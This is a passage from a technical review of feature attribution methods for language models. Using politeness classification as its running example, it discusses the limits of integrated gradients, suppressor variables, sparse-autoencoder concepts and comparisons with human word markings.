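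The reverse also happens. Two scores can behave identically around t = 1 and have different shares, because they differ at the distant baseline.

The general theorem treats the user's inference as a statistical test between two possible behaviours, such as "the score ignores small changes to this feature" and "the score responds to them". Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity (not the axiom of that name) is the probability of recognising the second. Both refer to the worst case over all possible models. For any method that is complete and linear, and any rule for reading its shares,

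specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The proof shows that every local behaviour can occur with every value of the share in some model, so a share cannot rule out either behaviour.

The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise-linear shape elsewhere, which is true of ordinary neural networks of moderate size. The theorem is about continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof also works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. Many words could replace "Ruby", so its share of the attribution against a baseline of zeros does not necessarily show whether "Python" would produce the same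 score.

Integrated gradients is both complete and linear, and the theorem limits what a user can conclude from its shares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes the theorem as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they reliably show whether the score responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the dependable approach is to state the question precisely and run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the score can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the user cares about changes to the feature of up to δ, and the smallest effect of interest is ε. Trying n random changes then never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect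 with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect it 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when features can act jointly. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Questions about single words often need fewer runs. For example, 30 runs are enough to test whether replacing "Ruby" with any of 30 other programming languages would lower the politeness score of one request by more than 0.5.

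### Whether real models are better behaved

The theorem covers every model in a rich class, including many that training would never produce. Real training data and learning algorithms might tend to produce models whose behaviour near the text resembles their behaviour along the path from the baseline to the text. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not rule this out.

The researchers offer two pieces of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived models. The first is a calculation for the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the share and the slope at x = 1 differ in sign in 25% to 50% of cases. The second is an experiment that trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. The researchers changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked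 whether attributions could predict the direction of the effect and whether it was large. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

This experiment is weaker evidence about language models. The features in the images were single pixels, and one pixel rarely matters as much as "please" does in a request. There is also no obvious way to change a word by 10%. Nguyen's deletion results on OLMoE show that integrated gradients can carry some information about which tokens matter to a language model, although the random order used for comparison is easy to beat. It seems that shares are often informative in practice, but the axioms don't guarantee this for a particular model and word.

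### Suppressor variables

The probe can mislead even if the attribution method divides its score perfectly. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem for classifiers trained on brain recordings, and it applies equally to probes. Suppose an activation has two entries:

h₁ = c + d

h₂ = d

Suppose h₁ = *c* + *d* and h₂ = *d*, where *c* is the concept, say politeness, and *d* is unrelated noise from the topic. The best probe is h₁ − h₂, with weights 1 and −1, because the noise cancels and leaves *c*. If *c* = 2 and *d* = 3, then h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 3, and with a baseline of zeros their shares of the probe's output are 5 and −3. The second entry, h₂, contains no information about politeness, yet its share looks like strong evidence of rudeness. Statisticians call such an entry a suppressor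 variable because it is unrelated to the target by itself but improves the prediction by removing noise from another variable.

A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another example, Haufe and colleagues construct two classes that differ only in the first entry. The first entry's correlation with the class is 0.83, and the second's is 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second entry twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

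Whether this affects the highlighted words depends on how each word changes the activation. If "Ruby" raises *d* by 1, both entries rise by 1, the score stays the same, and an accurate attribution gives "Ruby" zero. But if "script" raises h₂ by 1 and leaves h₁ unchanged, the score falls by 1 and "script" gets a share of −1, even though it didn't make the request less polite.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar two-entry problem with random noise. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual form of Shapley values all give the suppressor a non-zero share. A deletion test does too, because removing the suppressor makes the classifier's predictions worse, so such a test would confirm the highlight.

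### Patterns instead of weights, and what they cost

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into a pattern, which describes how strongly each entry varies with the probe's score:

pattern of entry j = Cov(hⱼ, S) / Var(S)

In the example, S = c, so the pattern is 1 for h₁ and 0 for the suppressor h₂. *Navigating Neural Space* applies the idea to concept vectors and shows that a pattern computed from two-class labels, instead of the probe's score, points in the same direction as the difference of means. Subtracting the means therefore also avoids suppressors, provided the noise has the same average in both classes.

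The cost is that a pattern no longer cancels noise. Used as a concept vector, it gives the score h₁ = c + d, which is 5 in the example where the true politeness is 2. Each choice of vector then produces its own false highlight:

| Word | Effect on the activation | Share with probe weights (1, −1) | Share with pattern (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "please" | raises c by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Ruby" | raises d by 1, and so both entries | 0 | 1 |
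| "script" | raises h₂ only | −1 | 0 |

Experiments on image networks show the same trade-off. *Navigating Neural Space* reports tests with concepts the researchers had inserted, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so they knew the true direction. Patterns were closer to this direction in every layer tested, but classifier weights better separated images with the concept from those without it.

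Patterns also include whatever tends to occur with the concept in the data. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that patterns for "beard" and "necktie" in photographs of celebrities point in similar directions, because both occur mostly in pictures of men. They add a training penalty that pushes the vectors of different concepts towards right angles, and report that the classes remain almost as well separated. But the researcher has to name and label the competing concepts in advance. And if a model represents politeness and Ruby along overlapping directions, forcing the vectors apart would misrepresent the model.

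In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) handle non-linear models by fitting a simple linear model around a single input and converting its weights into a pattern. This reduced false highlights on a benchmark with known answers. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between domains.

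### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether highlighting a suppressor is an error. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (*Explainable AI needs formalization*, 2024) think it is, because people who see a highlighted feature assume that it is statistically associated with the target. In their view, axioms such as sensitivity are useful sanity checks but don't define a correct explanation. The argument against calling it an error is that the share of −1 for "script" is faithful to S, which does fall by 1.

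*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines a related choice in how to compute Shapley values. Computing S(T), the score when only the words in T are known, requires filling in the other words. The interventional version draws them without regard to the known words. The observational version draws them from texts that contain the known words, so it respects correlations in the data. The two versions agree if the words are statistically independent.

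In the suppressor example, suppose *c* and *d* both average zero. The interventional shares are again 5 and −3. For the observational shares, suppose also that *c* and *d* are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Given only h₁ = 5, the best guess for the score is 2.5, since on average half of h₁ is due to *c*. Given only h₂, the best guess is 0, and given both, it is 2. The share of h₂ is the average of 0 − 0 and 2 − 2.5, which is −0.25, and the share of h₁ is the remaining 2.25. Taking correlations into account shrinks the suppressor's share but doesn't remove it. Wilming and colleagues' formulas also give the suppressor a non-zero share here.

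Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. For a model that predicts loan defaults, changing applicants' features in the order given by interventional values lowered the predicted risk much faster than using the observational order. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, observational values identified more of the 40. But observational values can also credit a feature that the model never uses. In a mortality model trained without body mass index, the index still received some credit because it correlates with features the model uses, such as waist circumference.

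In the opening request, an observational method can therefore highlight "Ruby" even if the politeness score doesn't depend on it, because requests about Ruby tend to contain more polite phrases. The interventional version is better for finding what raised S, but, like deletion, it produces texts that nobody would write.

### What an attribution claim must specify

Nguyen argues that an attribution for a generative language model has no fixed meaning until its author states five things, which together he calls an attribution contract:

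| Element | For a politeness score, for example |
|---|---|
| The score | v · h at layer 22 |
| What is held fixed | the reply written so far, or the selection of sub-networks |
| The output to be explained | the politeness of the request, or that of the reply |
| The process that generates the text | one token at a time, or gradual unmasking |
| The tokens that may receive a share | the request only, or also the system prompt and the reply |

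The last element matters because a model's own words become part of its input. In Nguyen's experiment, OLMoE answered 120 factual questions, and every token before the one being explained could receive a share of the score. The answer's earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute score and the question 25%, while much of the rest went to formatting tokens. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered. When he held the answer fixed and divided the score among prompt tokens only, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. Similarly, if a researcher measures the politeness of a reply and the high scores fall on the reply itself, they do not show which words in the request led to the polite tone.

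The choice of score also had a large effect on how the prompt tokens ranked. Nguyen attributed the same output token's raw score, probability and log probability to the prompt tokens. The resulting rankings correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62, even though probability and log probability always rank possible outputs identically. Attributing a probe's dot product could likewise give a different ranking from attributing the probability computed from it.

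Nguyen's contract doesn't specify which question a researcher should ask, and its five elements don't include the baseline. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for reporting attributions covers the baseline, the path and the meaning of a missing feature. For a concept score, the suppressor example is a reason to also report how the concept vector was found, since probe weights and a difference of means can highlight different words in the same request.

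### What theory can settle about a highlighted word

Suppose integrated gradients gives "Ruby" a share of 1.4 in the politeness score. If the calculation is accurate, the dummy axiom guarantees that the score depends on the embedding of "Ruby" for at least some inputs. Those inputs may all contain blends of "Ruby" and the baseline that no real text contains. A share of zero does not guarantee that the score is independent of the embedding, because the gradient can be positive on one part of the path from the baseline to the input and negative on another, and the two can cancel.

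The axioms cannot show whether replacing "Ruby" with "Python" would give the same score, but running the model on both texts can. They also cannot show whether "Ruby" is part of the concept of politeness, because they apply equally to any score, including one from a probe trained on mislabelled texts.

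## What researchers found by inspecting trained models

Researchers cannot predict from theory alone which cues a model will learn from real text, so they train one, look at the words it responds to, and judge whether those words belong to the concept. In *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, Aubakirova and Bansal (2016) did this with a small network trained on the Stanford politeness corpus.

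### The politeness network of 2016

Their model is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors called filters along the text. Each filter spans three, four or five neighbouring words and computes one number at each position. The network keeps only the largest number from each of its 225 filters across the whole request, and a final layer turns these maxima into probabilities for "polite" and "impolite".

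Aubakirova and Bansal trained the network on 1,523 Wikipedia requests and tested it on another 436. They used Stack Exchange data only to test how well the approach carried over. For comparison, they ran the 2013 classifier by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, which uses hand-built features based on ideas from politeness theory, such as indirection and deference.

| Classifier | Accuracy on Wikipedia | Accuracy on Stack Exchange |
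|---|---|---|
| Word counts only | 80.9% | 64.6% |
| Hand-built features | 82.6% | 65.2% |
| Hand-built features, revised after inspecting the network | 83.8% | 65.7% |
| Convolutional network | 85.8% | 66.4% |

People reached 86.7% and 80.9% on the original versions of the two tasks. The network came close to human accuracy on Wikipedia but fell far short on Stack Exchange, which suggests that some of the cues it relied on work only on Wikipedia.

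To see what the network had learned, Aubakirova and Bansal read the requests that activated each unit most strongly. Many of these clusters of requests matched known politeness strategies. One unit responded to "thanks for", and another to "would you", "could you" and "can you … please?". Two clusters matched nothing on the 2013 list. One contained indefinite pronouns, as in "am i missing something here?", and requests with such pronouns have an average politeness rating of −0.13. The other contained repeated punctuation such as "???", and requests with it average −0.71.

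### Why "help" outweighed "please"

Aubakirova and Bansal also made heatmaps from the gradient of the network's output with respect to each word's embedding. In one request, "please" and "could you" got some weight, but "help" got much more. They suggest that many Wikipedia requests are essentially requests for help, and that asking for help reduces the social distance between writer and reader. If so, "help" is part of what makes the request polite.

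But "help" may also be a topic word. Wikipedia editors who want help with an article may write more politely than those disputing a deletion. "Help" would then predict politeness in this corpus the way "Ruby" does on Stack Exchange.

The gradient could also be misleading. The network keeps only each filter's maximum score, so the gradient reaches only the window that produced that maximum. Suppose a window with "help" has the highest score on some filter, 3.0, and a window with "could you" scores 2.9. "Could you" gets no gradient through that filter, yet deleting "help" might lower the filter's output by only 0.1, because the "could you" window would then supply the maximum. The heatmaps also show absolute values, so a reader can't tell whether "help" counted for or against politeness.

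An experiment could distinguish between these interpretations. Researchers would take many requests containing "help", replace it with another verb that fits (for example, "Could you please check the infobox?"), run the network again and have people rate both versions.

| Network's politeness score | Human ratings | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | "Help" contributes to politeness |
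| Falls | Stay the same | The network uses "help" as a spurious cue |
| Stays the same | Either | The heatmap overstated the importance of "help" |

Explanations that fit a heatmap are easy to find. In another request, "hi" outweighed "can you please tell me", and Aubakirova and Bansal thought this matched the corpus, citing an average rating of 0.87 for greetings and 0.49 for "please". But 0.87 is the corpus figure for gratitude. Greetings average 0.43, slightly less than "please" in mid-sentence, so the ratings don't support this heatmap.

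### Adding the discovered cues to another classifier

Aubakirova and Bansal tested their two new cues, indefinite pronouns and repeated punctuation, by adding them to the hand-built classifier. They also removed five older pronoun features that had seemed unimportant in the network. With both changes, the classifier's accuracy on Wikipedia rose from 82.6% to 83.8%. They estimate that the additions and the removal each contributed about half of the improvement.

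The whole gain is about five of the 436 test requests, so the new cues account for two or three of them. On Stack Exchange, the revised classifier got about three more requests right out of 657. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Even a large gain would show only that the cues predict the ratings. For example, a classifier that can't tell 100 polite requests from 100 impolite ones would get half of them right. If 30 of the polite requests and 15 of the impolite ones mention Ruby, calling a request polite only when it mentions Ruby gets 30 + 85 = 115 of the 200 right, or 57.5%. The word "Ruby" would easily pass the check, even though it isn't polite. Repeated question marks do look like a real sign of impatience, but we judge that from knowing how people write online. "Something" is more doubtful, since the rudeness of "am i missing something here?" seems to come from the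 sarcasm of the whole phrase.

Features not designed to detect politeness can predict it well. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) reports that a classifier using only LIWC did about as well on the Stanford corpus as one using the 2013 features. LIWC is a general-purpose dictionary that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories.

Researchers can even use word statistics to make a model write politely. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) scored each token by how much more often it occurs in one class of the Wikipedia requests (polite, neutral or impolite) than in the others. While a Llama model with 8 billion parameters generated text, they raised the probability of high-scoring tokens among those that were already likely. GPT-4o judged that 77% of the texts had the intended tone,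 compared with 57% when the researchers only asked for that tone in the prompt. Words like "thanks" presumably score high for politeness, but the method would just as readily promote unrelated words that happen to be more common in polite requests. Polite output is therefore weak evidence that the words or vector used to produce it capture only politeness.

### Sparse features as a source of concepts

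In the 2016 network, researchers could read through what each unit responded to. Single units in large language models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now often train a sparse autoencoder to split activations into sparse features. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation h as a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to reconstruct h from it:

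z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here ĥ is the reconstruction of h, and training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to bring ĥ close to h. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. In the TopK version, the function σ keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without naming or labeling concepts in advance, so it can turn up features that nobody thought to look for, such as one for a news agency's name. A probe finds only the concept it was trained to detect, such as politeness.

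*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models that sort texts into categories. Its version, ClassifSAE, uses only the activation of the token just before the model's label. For the model Pythia-1B, z has 4,096 entries, ten of which can be active for any one text.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

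0.01 · (reconstruction error) + 1 · (classification error) + 0.01 · (excess activity)

The classification error measures how poorly a simple linear classifier predicts the language model's label from a small group of the features. Minimizing it pushes the information relevant to the label into that group, from which the researchers extracted about 20 concepts. The last penalty applies to any feature that is active in more than 10% of the texts in a training batch, which discourages features that activate on almost every text. To name a concept, the researchers gave GPT-4 the 20 texts that activated it most and asked for keywords.

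The concepts affect the model's decisions. In a collection of news articles, switching off one ClassifSAE concept where it was active changed the label Pythia-1B assigned in 22% of cases on average, compared with 3% for a concept from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But the training favors concepts that carry information about the label, and these can include spurious cues the model relies on.

### The news agency's name

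To find out which words activate a concept, Le Bail and colleagues apply integrated gradients to its activation and add up the result over each token's embedding. For feature j, when it is among the ten active ones, the activation is

zⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ

where wⱼ is the matching row of W_enc. This is a concept score plus a constant, so the method is the same as for a politeness probe. As with the sub-networks of OLMoE, a feature can jump into or out of the top ten along the integration path, so the shares may not add up to the correct total. Applying integrated gradients to wⱼ · h would avoid these jumps.

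Le Bail and colleagues illustrate the method with an article about Lithuania's 94–90 victory over the United States in Olympic men's basketball. The correct category was Sport, but Pythia-1B classified it as World. Of the three active concepts, two were associated with Sport and one with World. The attribution for the World concept highlighted "(AFP) AFP", the marker of the news agency Agence France-Presse. The researchers think that the marker triggered this concept because it often appears in world news, and that the concept's high activation led to the wrong label.

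An agency's name doesn't indicate whether an article is about sport, so if this explanation is right, the marker is clearly a spurious cue. The fault would be in the language model, which had learned to associate the marker with world news. The wrong label makes this explanation more credible, because something in the article must have misled the model.

However, "Lithuania" and "United States" are also common in world news and could have contributed. Le Bail and colleagues describe gradient-based attributions as noisy and often diffuse. Deleting "(AFP) AFP" and running the model again would show whether the label changes to Sport, and counting the agency's articles in each category would show how strong the cue is in the training data. Le Bail and colleagues also applied a rival method, HI-Concept, to the same article and found its attributions uninformative. They were judging how plausible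 the attributions look to a reader, and HI-Concept's less readable attributions could still be faithful to its own concepts.

### Politeness and informality in large models

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested their impoliteness vector by adding it to a model's activations while the model wrote, which made the text ruder. This is evidence that the vector is related to rudeness, but it doesn't determine the vector's exact direction. The researchers also extracted vectors for impoliteness and other traits early in OLMo-3-7B's training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (an angle of about 73 degrees), yet early vectors could already steer the finished model. Attribution using two vectors this far apart could give "Ruby" very different shares, even though both vectors pass the steering test.

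The vectors for impoliteness and "evil" (a wish to harm or manipulate people) changed in parallel during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of the two may be intertwined. If so, a politely worded threat could raise the impoliteness score, and a faithful attribution would highlight the threatening words.

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, studied informal language, a close relative of impoliteness, in the model Gemma-2-9B-IT. To avoid finding features that merely detect slang vocabulary, they chose words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire." They read the sparse features only at that word and ranked each feature by

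Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

The researchers did this separately for English, Hebrew and Russian. Nine features were among the top 100 in all three languages at one layer, and ten were at a deeper layer. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was 7. The shared features are therefore unlikely to be cues from one language's vocabulary.

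This design controls for the word itself but not for the words around it. Attention can carry information from "movie" and "straight" into the activation at "fire", so a feature for talk about entertainment could rank highly in all three languages. No single feature covered informality well. When one feature was active, the token was slang about 97% of the time, but the feature was active on only 24% of the slang tokens. An attribution for this feature would miss most informal language.

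*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) presents heatmaps of sparse features for personality traits. The features are active on relevant words but also on commas, full stops and conjunctions. The paper takes this as a sign that the features represent traits built up from many parts of a text. But the heatmaps show only where a feature is active, so they don't show that a comma triggered it.

### When a feature's label is wrong

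The name of a sparse feature is usually a guess based on the texts that activate it most, and the guess can be badly wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose existing label was "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to match that label did not activate the feature, which instead responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found that a feature labelled as mentions of climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

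A label may also fit only part of a feature's range. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest activating texts contained chatbot disclaimers about being an AI. When they added the feature's direction at moderate strength, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving disclaimers, although only a minority of these outputs were fully coherent. With a similar feature, Gemma-2-2B switched cleanly from disclaimers to a collective "we". Likewise, a feature labeled "politeness" because of its strongest examples could respond to something else in an ordinary request.

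Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, offer a reason why sparse features might favour cue words. They model an activation as a fixed cue plus a part that varies from text to text:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue, and g is spread at random over many other directions. The sparse code minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute feature activations. When the directions are at right angles, this shrinks every entry towards zero by λ/2 and sets entries smaller than λ/2 to zero.

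Suppose the cue has size 1. The varying part also has a typical length of 1, but it is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. With λ = 0.4, the cue shrinks by 0.2 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. Most entries of the varying part are smaller than 0.2, so they become zero. Ma and colleagues' theorem implies that at most about 5% of the varying part's squared length survives on average. The sparse code therefore represents almost only the cue, even though the two parts were equally large in the activation.

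Politeness may work similarly, since "please" always looks the same but people can be indirect in many ways. A feature that separates polite from impolite texts could then do little more than detect "please". Attributing its activation to that word would be faithful and plausible, but the feature would miss indirect requests such as "I was wondering whether you had a moment to look at the loop."

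Experiments by Ma and colleagues fit this account. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features that best separated texts with step-by-step reasoning from other texts. They then took a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature, such as "wait", and inserted them into texts without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features they examined, they used a language model to find texts without reasoning that activated the features, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature met the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning itself, though these criteria are strict.

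### What inspection can and cannot show

Inspection is a good way to find possible spurious cues. Researchers did not need to know about the AFP marker beforehand to find it in a heatmap, whereas to test a model by replacing words, they must first choose the words. One convincing example is also enough to show that a model can use a spurious cue.

The published examples are not representative, so they don't show how often networks rely on spurious cues. Aubakirova and Bansal's published heatmaps all come from requests that the network classified correctly, where a sensible-looking explanation is easiest to find. Le Bail and colleagues' example comes from an error, where a spurious cue is more likely. Estimating how common these cues are would require a random sample of texts.

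Failing to find a concept is also only weak evidence that the model lacks it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits for which the standard procedure found no usable direction in a model. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the same model recovered at least one of these traits. So even if a search finds no "Ruby" feature, "Ruby" could still influence the politeness score.

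## Comparisons with the words people mark

Researchers usually judge for themselves whether a word highlighted by input attribution belongs to the concept. A more independent test is to have other people mark the words they think belong, without seeing the highlights, then measure how well the marks and highlights match.

### The Hummingbird marks

Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021), in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, built Hummingbird, a dataset of the words people marked in 500 short texts. The texts came from the Stanford politeness corpus, film reviews, tweets labelled for offensiveness and tweets labelled for emotion. In late 2020, 622 workers in the United States judged the texts for eight styles, including politeness, sentiment and joy. Three workers judged each text for each style. If they thought a text had the style, they highlighted the words that gave them this impression.

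For politeness, a highlighted word counts as 1 if the worker took it as a polite cue and −1 if the worker took it as an impolite one. A word without a highlight counts as 0. The word's human score is the mean over the three workers:

H = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃) / 3

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model much smaller than today's, to classify the same styles. They used integrated gradients, with zeros as the baseline, to divide each classifier's output among the words.

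Across the vocabulary, the correlation between the scores from people's marks and those from BERT's attributions was only 0.288 for joy and 0.273 for sentiment. At 0.288, one set of scores accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. Hayati and colleagues single out joy and sentiment as styles with relatively good agreement, and show the correlation for politeness only as a bar in a chart. A simple word-count measure did worse than BERT, so the attributions contain some information about style beyond word frequency.

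The words with the clearest agreement and disagreement about politeness were:

| High score from | Words |
|---|---|
| People and BERT | lovely, delightful, loving, smart, trouble |
| People only | hilarious, thank, moved, good, clear |
| BERT only | disappointed, scenes, suffers, hi, optimism |

### What a disputed word can reveal

"Scenes" looks like a spurious cue. Hayati and colleagues think BERT learned most such cues from biased training data, as a classifier might learn "Ruby" from Stack Exchange. But "scenes" probably comes from the film reviews, and the politeness classifier, which was trained on requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, may rarely have seen it. The classifier gives every film review some probability of being polite, and integrated gradients divides the result among the review's words. The attribution to "scenes" may therefore reflect erratic behaviour on unfamiliar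 texts. Counting how often the word appears in polite and impolite training requests would help decide between these explanations.

BERT's highlight of "hi", by contrast, is reasonable because greetings are a known politeness strategy, and the workers may have overlooked the word. Their instructions may have contributed, because the words marked in the examples, such as "delicious" and "boring", had strong meanings of their own, and none were everyday courtesies.

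The most puzzling word is "thank", which people marked but BERT's attribution scored low. Even the 2016 politeness network had learned to respond to thanks, so it would be surprising if a BERT classifier trained on the same kind of requests had not. The attribution may have understated the word's effect, or "thank" may have occurred mostly in tweets, which differ from the requests the classifier was trained on.

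A disagreement is therefore a reason to examine a word more closely. If replacing "scenes" with another noun changes the politeness score, the classifier relies on the word, and the fact that people did not mark it suggests a spurious cue. If the score stays the same, the attribution is probably wrong.

### Rare words, context and subjectivity

Hayati and colleagues give three possible reasons for the weak match between BERT and people: attributions for rare words are noisy, BERT takes in more context than people who pick out the most obvious words, and style is subjective.

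The evidence is clearest for rare words. For offensiveness, the correlation was 0.224 for words that appear more often, compared with 0.088 overall. The researchers averaged the shares of each word's pieces, which may have added to the problem. A word whose three pieces have shares of 0.3 each gets 0.3, although its pieces contribute 0.9 in total. Tokenizers split rare words more often than common ones, so averaging tends to shrink the scores of rare words. The match was weak even for the more frequent words.

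Context could explain some of the opposite signs. In one text, people marked "understand", "like" and "accept" as polite, but the attribution to politeness was positive for "accept" and negative for the other two. "I understand" can introduce an objection, so a negative attribution may be right in some sentences. The study did not test whether that was the case here.

The workers also disagreed with one another. On average, they agreed on 73.2% of whole-text labels but on only 27.7% of words. For politeness, the figures were 62.8% and 27.4%. Noisy marks limit the correlation that any attribution can reach. If the attribution itself had no random error, the relation would be

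observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the proportion of the variation in the human scores that isn't chance. With a reliability of 0.5, a perfect attribution would reach only 0.71, and an observed correlation of 0.288 would correspond to a true one of 0.41. For noise in the marks to be the whole explanation, the reliability would have to be as low as 0.08.

The politeness classifier was also the weakest of the eight, with an F1 score of 69.4 out of 100, while the others scored between 78.2 and 98.0. (F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.) Hayati and colleagues counted every request rated above 0 as polite and all others as impolite. They therefore kept the middling requests that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had left out because raters disagreed about them. A classifier trained on such uncertain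 labels may well pick up odd cues.

### Training a model to highlight the marked words

The human marks were fairly predictable. In *StyLEx*, Hayati, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a BERT-based classifier to predict both the style of a text and the marks on its words. They first trained it on Hummingbird, then used it to predict marks for the much larger original datasets, and trained a second version on those datasets with the predicted marks. On held-out Hummingbird texts, StyLEx's word scores correlated with the human ones at 0.44 on average and 0.61 for sentiment. For integrated gradients applied to an ordinary BERT classifier, the correlations were 0.04 on average and 0.12 for sentiment. Noise in the marks limits both methods equally, so it can't explain this gap.

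For joy, integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.03 on the held-out texts, compared with 0.288 in the earlier study. The earlier study compared scores across the whole vocabulary, while the later one pooled the words of a small test set. Such correlations evidently depend a lot on the texts and the calculation.

StyLEx was trained to match people's marks, so its highlights are plausible but not necessarily faithful. Its final layer receives BERT's activations as well as the word scores, so it could highlight "please" and still base its decision on "Ruby".

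The StyLEx paper reports a sufficiency test as evidence of faithfulness, in which a new BERT classifier was trained on the highlighted words alone. For politeness, the new classifier reached an F1 score of 63.1 with StyLEx's words and 43.9 with those from integrated gradients. But it learns its own way of using these words, so the test measures how well they predict politeness labels. A plausible list may do this better than a faithful one. If the original classifier relied on "scenes", a faithful list would have to include that word, which would probably lower the new classifier's score.

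Training on human marks may still have reduced the reliance on topic words. On business emails, a kind of text absent from the politeness training data, StyLEx scored 74.2 and ordinary BERT 71.5. On the original requests, StyLEx scored slightly lower than BERT, with 65.8 against 68.0. One request that StyLEx misclassified began "please put them all back" and has a rating of −0.38. StyLEx highlighted "please" as a polite cue and classified the request as polite, while ordinary BERT classified it correctly. The highlight was plausible but misleading, because an opening "please" usually goes with a low rating in the politeness corpus.

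### Written explanations and expert criteria

Another way to learn why a model considers a text polite is to ask it for a written explanation. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You et al., 2025) evaluates such explanations against expert criteria in seven tasks. In the politeness task, a model rates a snippet of conversation from 1 to 5 and explains its rating. The criteria cover strategies such as apologies, honorifics and indirectness. An AI research tool drafted the criteria for every task, and experts then revised them, with psychologists revising those for politeness. Across the seven tasks, the experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged, so the criteria also reflect a language model's account of what experts look for.

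To score an explanation, a language model splits it into claims and rejects those that the text doesn't support or that don't explain the rating. It then compares the remaining claims with the criteria. A claim gets 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match, and 0 if it has no match or was rejected. The explanation's score is the average over all claims. Suppose an explanation for the Ruby request makes four claims: the writer gives thanks (1), uses "Could you please" (1), sounds friendly (0.5) and mentions Ruby (0). Its score is 2.5/4, or 0.63.

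Havaldar and colleagues tested six models available in January 2026. When they asked for an explanation without further guidance, average politeness scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. In interviews, experts largely agreed with the automatic scoring, especially in physics and psychology. Across the seven tasks, the researchers found no consistent relation between explanation scores and the models' accuracy.

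These scores measure plausibility. If the explanation of the Ruby request left out the claim about Ruby, its score would rise to 2.5/3, or 0.83, even if "Ruby" had influenced the rating. This is because the scoring never changes the text and asks the model to rate it again. High scores show that the models can describe politeness in terms that psychologists accept, but they are weak evidence about which words the models relied on.

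### A few tokens with the clearest signal

Comparing attributions of internal concept scores with human labels is closer to the original problem. *SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, does this for several collections of texts in which labelled spans show where a concept occurs. One difficulty, which also affects activation maps, is that concept scores vary a great deal from token to token, even within a span that clearly expresses the concept. In "I love reading positive stories!! Happy for you, OP!", only a few tokens have unusually high scores for joy.

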